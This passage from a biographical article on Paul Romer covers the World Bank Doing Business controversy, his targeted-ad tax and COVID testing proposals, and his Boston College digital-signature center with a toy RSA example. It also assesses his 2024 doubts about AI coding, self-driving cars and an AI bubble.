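Many researchers resented the rules and Romer's blunt manner. In May 2017 the Bank announced that Kristalina Georgieva, its chief executive, would take over managing the department. Romer kept his title and advisory role, but he no longer controlled the research.

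### How the Doing Business ranking worked

Doing Business scored about 190 countries on ten topics, such as starting a company, getting electricity and paying taxes. In the later editions, the Bank converted each measurement to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) ÷ (worst value − best value)

If registering a company takes 5 days in the best country and 105 in the worst, a country where it takes 25 days scores 80. The Bank averaged the scores within each topic, took the simple average of the ten topics, and ranked the countries by the result.

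A country could therefore fall in the rankings without changing any of its laws. If the Bank added a new measurement that reduced a country's tax score from 80 to 60, its overall score would drop by 2 points. If twelve other countries had scores within those 2 points, it would fall twelve places. The 2017 edition expanded the tax topic to include what happens after a company files its return, such as how long a refund takes.

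Chile fell from 34th place in the 2014 ranking to 41st, 48th and 57th in the next three years, then recovered slightly to 55th, according to figures in Scroll.in. Most of the fall came under Michelle Bachelet, a socialist president. Chile had done better under her conservative predecessor, Sebastián Piñera. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, examined the data and attributed the swings largely to changes in method.

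### Romer's accusation and resignation

On 12 January 2018 the Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Romer said he would recalculate the rankings for at least the previous four years. Marginal Revolution's *The Doing Business Index is being recalibrated* (2018) quotes the newspaper's report that Romer said political motives among Bank staff had potentially tainted Chile's results. He also apologised to Chile. He told the newspaper that business conditions had not got worse under Bachelet on the things the Bank had measured before, a statement Quartz also reported. He published his own recalculation on his blog.

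Bachelet demanded a full investigation. According to *The World Bank's Deregulation Guide Goes Down in Flames*, some Chilean officials suggested that the poor ranking had helped Piñera win the presidency again the month before. Augusto Lopez-Claros, the Chilean economist who had run Doing Business, told Quartz that the changes were improvements made openly to the method, and he called the idea that they targeted Chile "wholly without merit".

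Four days after the interview, Romer withdrew the most serious part of the accusation. He wrote on his blog that he had given the impression that he suspected political manipulation, but added, "This was not what I meant to say or thought I said." The World Bank (2018) quoted this in a statement on Lopez-Claros two days later. Romer still thought the Bank should have explained more clearly how much of Chile's fall came from changes in method. He resigned on 24 January, after 15 months in the job.

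His narrower criticism was sound. According to the Center for Global Development, Martin Ravallion, a former head of the Bank's research department, argued that the Bank should admit the index's huge uncertainty whether or not anybody had manipulated it. But the method's instability was not evidence that somebody had designed it to hurt Chile. The Bank hired two outside academics, Randall Morck and Ji Shou, to investigate, and in 2018 they reported no evidence of manipulation in Chile's case.

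### Manipulation elsewhere and the end of the ranking

Later inquiries did find manipulation of other countries' data. In August 2020 the Bank suspended Doing Business because of irregularities in the data. Its review that December found improper changes affecting China in the 2018 edition, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. With the correct data, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th.

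The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate further, reported in September 2021 that senior leaders, including Georgieva, had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Georgieva denied wrongdoing. She was by then head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board kept her in office after its own review. The 2018 edition had come out in autumn 2017, when Romer was still chief economist but no longer managed the department.

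The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings. It began publishing a replacement, Business Ready, in 2024, with separate scores for each topic and no overall ranking.

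## Boston College, digital signatures and doubts about AI

After winning the Nobel Prize, Romer stayed at NYU for another five years. During that time he proposed two large policies, a tax on online advertising and coronavirus testing for the whole American population.

### A tax on targeted advertising

In May 2019 Romer proposed a tax on the money that companies such as Google and Facebook earn from targeted online adverts. He had begun to worry about the companies' political power at a dinner in Chile, where senior members of a big political party credited their election success to Facebook's adverts. He had advised the US Department of Justice in its antitrust case against Microsoft, but he no longer expected much from antitrust law, because a case can take up to ten years and the company may be four times as large by then.

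In *FAQs on Targeted Digital Ad Tax*, Romer wrote that he hoped companies would find ways to avoid the proposed tax on targeted digital adverts. He wanted platforms to charge subscriptions, because a company funded by subscriptions doesn't need to track everything its users do. The tax would apply to revenue rather than profits because a company can move its profits to a low-tax country on paper, whereas the person who sees an advert lives in a particular place.

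In a detailed version from 2021, Romer set the tax rate at zero for a firm's first $5 billion of yearly American ad revenue and at over 70% for anything above $60 billion. A firm with $60 billion would owe about $22 billion, and could save all of it by switching to subscriptions. If it kept the adverts but split into two equal firms, each would owe about $5 billion, a saving of $12 billion a year. Romer chose steep rates to make the saving from a split larger. A schedule with a top rate of 50% could raise the same $22 billion, but a split would save only $7.5 billion.

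In January 2020, Romer testified for a bill to tax digital advertising in Maryland, which a year later became the first American state with such a tax. Maryland's lawmakers mainly wanted money for schools. Their top rate was 10%, too low to make Google change its business, and the tax brought in about $93 million in 2022, according to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax*. Tax Foundation's *Maryland digital advertising tax*, which criticizes the bill, points out that Romer had proposed a federal tax on a kind of advertising he considered harmful, and that his aim was never to raise revenue.

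On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down the state's digital advertising tax and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV. Federal law bars states from taxing online services while leaving similar offline services untaxed, and the court saw little difference between digital adverts and billboards. It also found that the tax violated free speech and intruded on Congress's power over interstate trade, as AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reported. Maryland intends to appeal. Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar laws, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

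Most of the ruling concerns what a state may do, so Congress could probably still pass something like Romer's version. It has not done so. In 2024, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed an even broader tax, a flat 50% on ad revenue above $500 million.

### Testing everyone for the coronavirus

In April 2020, when most of the United States was under lockdown, Romer argued that governments had to lock down nearly everybody only because they did not know who was infectious. If they tested every resident every two weeks and isolated those who tested positive, everyone else could go back to work. This would take about 25 million tests a day, and the country was then testing around 150,000 people a day. Romer estimated the cost at $100 billion a year, against losses of $500 billion for each month of lockdown.

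He wanted the government to pay for testing, since testing a healthy-looking person mostly protects other people. He also wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, to let university laboratories do the work. In Conversations with Tyler's *Paul Romer on a Culture of Science and Working Hard (Ep. 96)* (2020), he said that he usually defends regulation but that the FDA was being far too strict, because "tests don't hurt people". That is a little too simple, because at 25 million tests a day, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would mean telling about 25,000 healthy people a day to isolate.

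The United States never tested on anything like this scale, but Slovakia came close for a few weeks. In late 2020 it set out to test its entire population of 5.5 million and found more than 50,000 infections. Ordinary testing had found only 40,801 since March, according to *The impact of repeated mass antigen testing for COVID-19*. Romer was therefore right that many infections were going unnoticed. *The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia* (Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of people infected fell by about 80% in the 41 counties that tested twice.

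Slovakia also restricted movement at the time and quarantined the households of people who tested positive, so testing does not explain the whole decline. Romer had doubted that forced quarantine was necessary, and thought most people would stay home once they knew they were infectious. The Slovak campaign does not show whether he was right. The country had a severe wave that winter, after the mass testing stopped, which fits Romer's view that testing has to continue until a vaccine arrives.

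### The move to Boston College

Romer moved to Boston College in autumn 2023. Andy Boynton, the dean of its Carroll School of Management, had first emailed him in the early 1990s. After Romer spoke at a conference in 2022, Boynton asked whether he would consider working there. Romer became the first Seidner University Professor, a chair that Marc Seidner, a college trustee, and his family paid for. He belongs to the finance department, not the economics department, and directs the Center for the Economics of Ideas, which the Seidners' money helped to start.

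The center's work follows from his growth theory. Ideas are nonrival, so anyone can use a good one, but people will use it only if they trust where it came from. In Boston College's *Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer to join BC as Seidner University Professor*, he said that economists had not understood how much the spread of ideas depends on trust, and so had not foreseen how targeted advertising could damage it.

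He also had a personal reason to care. Carroll Capital reported that in 2023 somebody set up an account on X with a name very close to his and invited Romer's followers to invest in a dubious cryptocurrency fund. His first course at Boston College, in spring 2024, was "Digital Self-Defense with Python". Students learn to program in Python, which Romer taught himself in 2018, and to check whether a digital message is genuine.

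### How a digital signature works

The center's main project is software that makes digital signatures easy enough for everyday use. A signature uses two matching keys, both very large numbers. The author keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.

1. The author's software reduces the file to a fingerprint, a number of fixed length. Changing a single comma in the file gives a different fingerprint.
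2. The software combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, which the author sends along with the file.
3. The reader's software works out the fingerprint of the file it received, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

RSA is one of the methods the center plans to support. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 55, the private key is 27, and the file's fingerprint is 8. The author raises 8 to the power of 27 and divides by 55. The remainder, 2, is the signature. The reader raises 2 to the power of 3 and gets 8, which matches the fingerprint. If somebody has altered the file on the way, its fingerprint will be a different number, say 14, and the check will fail.

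With numbers this small, anybody can work out the private key, because 55 is 5 × 11. A typical real key uses a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody is publicly known to have factored one that long.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file's contents are true. The reader also needs to know that the public key belongs to the person named, so the center plans a public registry that will check people's identity before they can upload a key.

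A forger can also delete the signature. Oregon State University's *Authenticity through Cryptographic Signing* explains that signing only protects people who agree to use it all the time. Romer's impostor on X would not have needed to forge a signature, because nobody expected Romer's messages to carry one. If Romer's followers had expected a signature, they would have noticed that it was missing.

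### The objection about anonymity

Distrusting everything unsigned would hurt people with good reason to stay anonymous. When Romer discussed signatures in his 2024 class, a student said that whistleblowers have to be anonymous "or else they're vulnerable to attack". Romer replied that false accusations from trolls and anonymous whistleblowers were a growing problem. He said that nobody would trust a person who insisted on "meeting with you in a gorilla mask", and he did not think anyone really needed to be anonymous.

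This does not answer the student. An honest person who reports a crime by their employer may still lose their job, and the mask allows them to speak. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, similarly fears "pernicious effects on freedom" from schemes in which cameras sign the videos they record.

Romer could have given a better reply by applying his own principle. He told Carroll Capital that what matters is who vouches for a message, and that person need not be its source. A journalist can check a whistleblower's identity, keep it secret and sign the article. The whistleblower could also sign with a key that has no name attached, so readers can tell that several messages come from the same person without learning who it is. The mathematics works just as well without a name, since only a registry of verified identities connects a key to a person.

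### What the center has built

Digital signatures are already routine in banking and in the connections between browsers and websites, where users never notice them. PGP, a program from 1991, let people sign their own emails, but most people found it too hard to use. The center is trying to remove that difficulty, and its plans include several programs:

- Anchor creates keys, signs files and checks signatures.
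- Cleat only checks signatures, for readers who do not want to sign anything.
- Gennaker shares documents that contain both text and working code, so that a reader can rerun an author's calculations.
- TrySail lets beginners write Python without a complicated installation, and explains each line as it runs.

The signing tools do not appear to have been released publicly. The Center for the Economics of Ideas reported in *Authenticity in the Digital Age* that Romer and a programmer had tested Anchor's keys and signatures on Windows and Mac computers. Its developers had built the registry and tried it internally, but had not yet set up the servers to host it. In June 2026, Bole (2026) still described the center as creating the signature tools.

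TrySail, which Romer developed with his colleague Sam Ransbotham, is further along. Another professor tried it with 30 students in one section of the school's required Python course and said that "it just worked". That is encouraging, but neither she nor the center has published a comparison with students who learned without it. Romer has more experience with this sort of software than with cryptography, since Aplia also gave students immediate feedback on their work.

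### Romer's doubts about AI in 2024

When he joined Boston College, Romer cited the daily news about AI as evidence that producing ideas now matters more than producing objects. By May 2024 he thought the excitement about AI had gone too far. He explained why in *AI Hype and Skepticism*, an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast with Ransbotham and the consultant Shervin Khodabandeh, and in an interview with Bloomberg TV on 29 May. Bloomberg summarised the TV interview in *Nobel laureate Romer says AI hype risks repeat of crypto bubble*.

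Romer argued mainly that fast early progress misleads people. They expect the pace to continue and fail to notice how soon each further improvement takes more effort. Jones raised a similar objection to Romer's 1990 growth equation, which left out that kind of slowdown.

Romer expected a lack of data to limit AI's progress. Developers had improved their models by using more computing power and more text. More computing power was, he said, "just more machines, more chips", but developers would eventually run out of text.

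AI kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026, even though the supply of human writing is limited. Developers partly got around the shortage by having models attempt problems in mathematics and programming, checking the answers automatically, and training the models on the successful attempts. This lets developers use more computing power to produce more training material, a possibility Romer left out. The method works best in areas such as programming, where a computer can check the answer.

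### Can AI write software?

Romer said on the podcast that the biggest misconception about AI is that it can write software. He said this was "claiming way too much".

He was soon proved wrong. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

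The weaker claim that writing code is only part of making software would have been easier to defend. Somebody still has to decide what a program should do, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

That is closer to what Romer said elsewhere in the podcast. He expected the best results from tools that make a person more powerful, and poor ones from attempts to replace the person. He insisted that this was a practical point, not an ethical one, because a human would have to stay involved "just to get the job done". For example, he found speech-to-text software very good but still had to correct its transcripts. Khodabandeh agreed that people would remain necessary but expected the work to need far fewer of them. Google's figure does not show which of them is right, because it measures the share of code that AI wrote, not the number of engineers the work took.

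### Self-driving cars and the bubble

Romer's favourite cautionary example was the self-driving car, which he called "a bust". Developers had progressed quickly at first, then got stuck on rare situations that are hard to anticipate. Apple had just cancelled its car project. He expected driverless vehicles to succeed mainly in special settings such as farms, where tractors could steer themselves.

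In the same month, Waymo, a sister company of Google, said it was providing more than 50,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars. By April 2025 the figure was above 250,000, all in ordinary American cities. The cars took many years longer than their makers had promised, so Romer was right that the last stretch of development would be slow, but he was wrong to conclude that nobody would complete it.

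He also argued that voters would not accept machines that kill people, even if human drivers killed more. What happened to Cruise, a rival of Waymo, gives his argument some support. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later. But California let Waymo keep operating, so the public seems to judge companies separately.

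On Bloomberg TV, Romer predicted that within two years people would look back and say "it really was a bubble". The two years ended in May 2026 with the boom still under way. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, largely on AI, according to Brookings. In December 2025 the economist Paul Krugman was still describing "a giant AI boom" in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*. Investors may yet lose a great deal of money, as many did on railways in the 1840s, though the railways were still useful. Romer had also said that people were overestimating where the technology was going, but over those two years he was mostly the one underestimating it.

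### What he wanted from AI

Romer did not want to stop AI. He said he had once been the most optimistic economist he knew and had correctly predicted in the 1980s that technology would take off, but had not foreseen how unequally Americans would share the gains. He pointed to life expectancy, which had kept rising for college graduates while falling for some people with only a high school education.

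His main hope for AI was in education. He put some trust in companies such as Khan Academy and Duolingo, which use AI to teach, but he wanted better evidence that their methods work. So far they seemed to have succeeded with people who were already good at learning, and he wanted AI to help "the bottom half of the class". But in his own classes he saw students asking ChatGPT one question at a time about Python, when they would have learned more from reading good documentation.

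He also worried that people would learn less at work if companies used AI to get more output from less skilled workers. People learn less in a year on the job than in a year at school, but far more people are working than studying, so a society may gain about as much skill from its workplaces as from its schools. Romer suggested that governments could subsidise jobs, for example in manufacturing, and pay for this with taxes on high earners, machines or even transistors. Firms would then have a reason to keep people they might otherwise replace. He offered these as options to try, without rates or cost estimates, so they are much less developed than his advertising tax.

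Romer would slow technology down only as a last resort. He said that if the alternative were losing democracy and the rule of law, he "wouldn't have much trouble making that choice". In 2024 he did not think things had reached that point, and he doubted that slowing down was feasible.

By June 2026 he sounded more impressed by AI's ability to code. He told Bole that coding was becoming "very powerful, and very dangerous", partly because of AI-generated tools, and that people would have to "run fast to stay ahead of it". This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 view that AI cannot write software. But it strengthens the case for his course, since people who can get a program from an AI in seconds still need a way to know whether it is safe to run.
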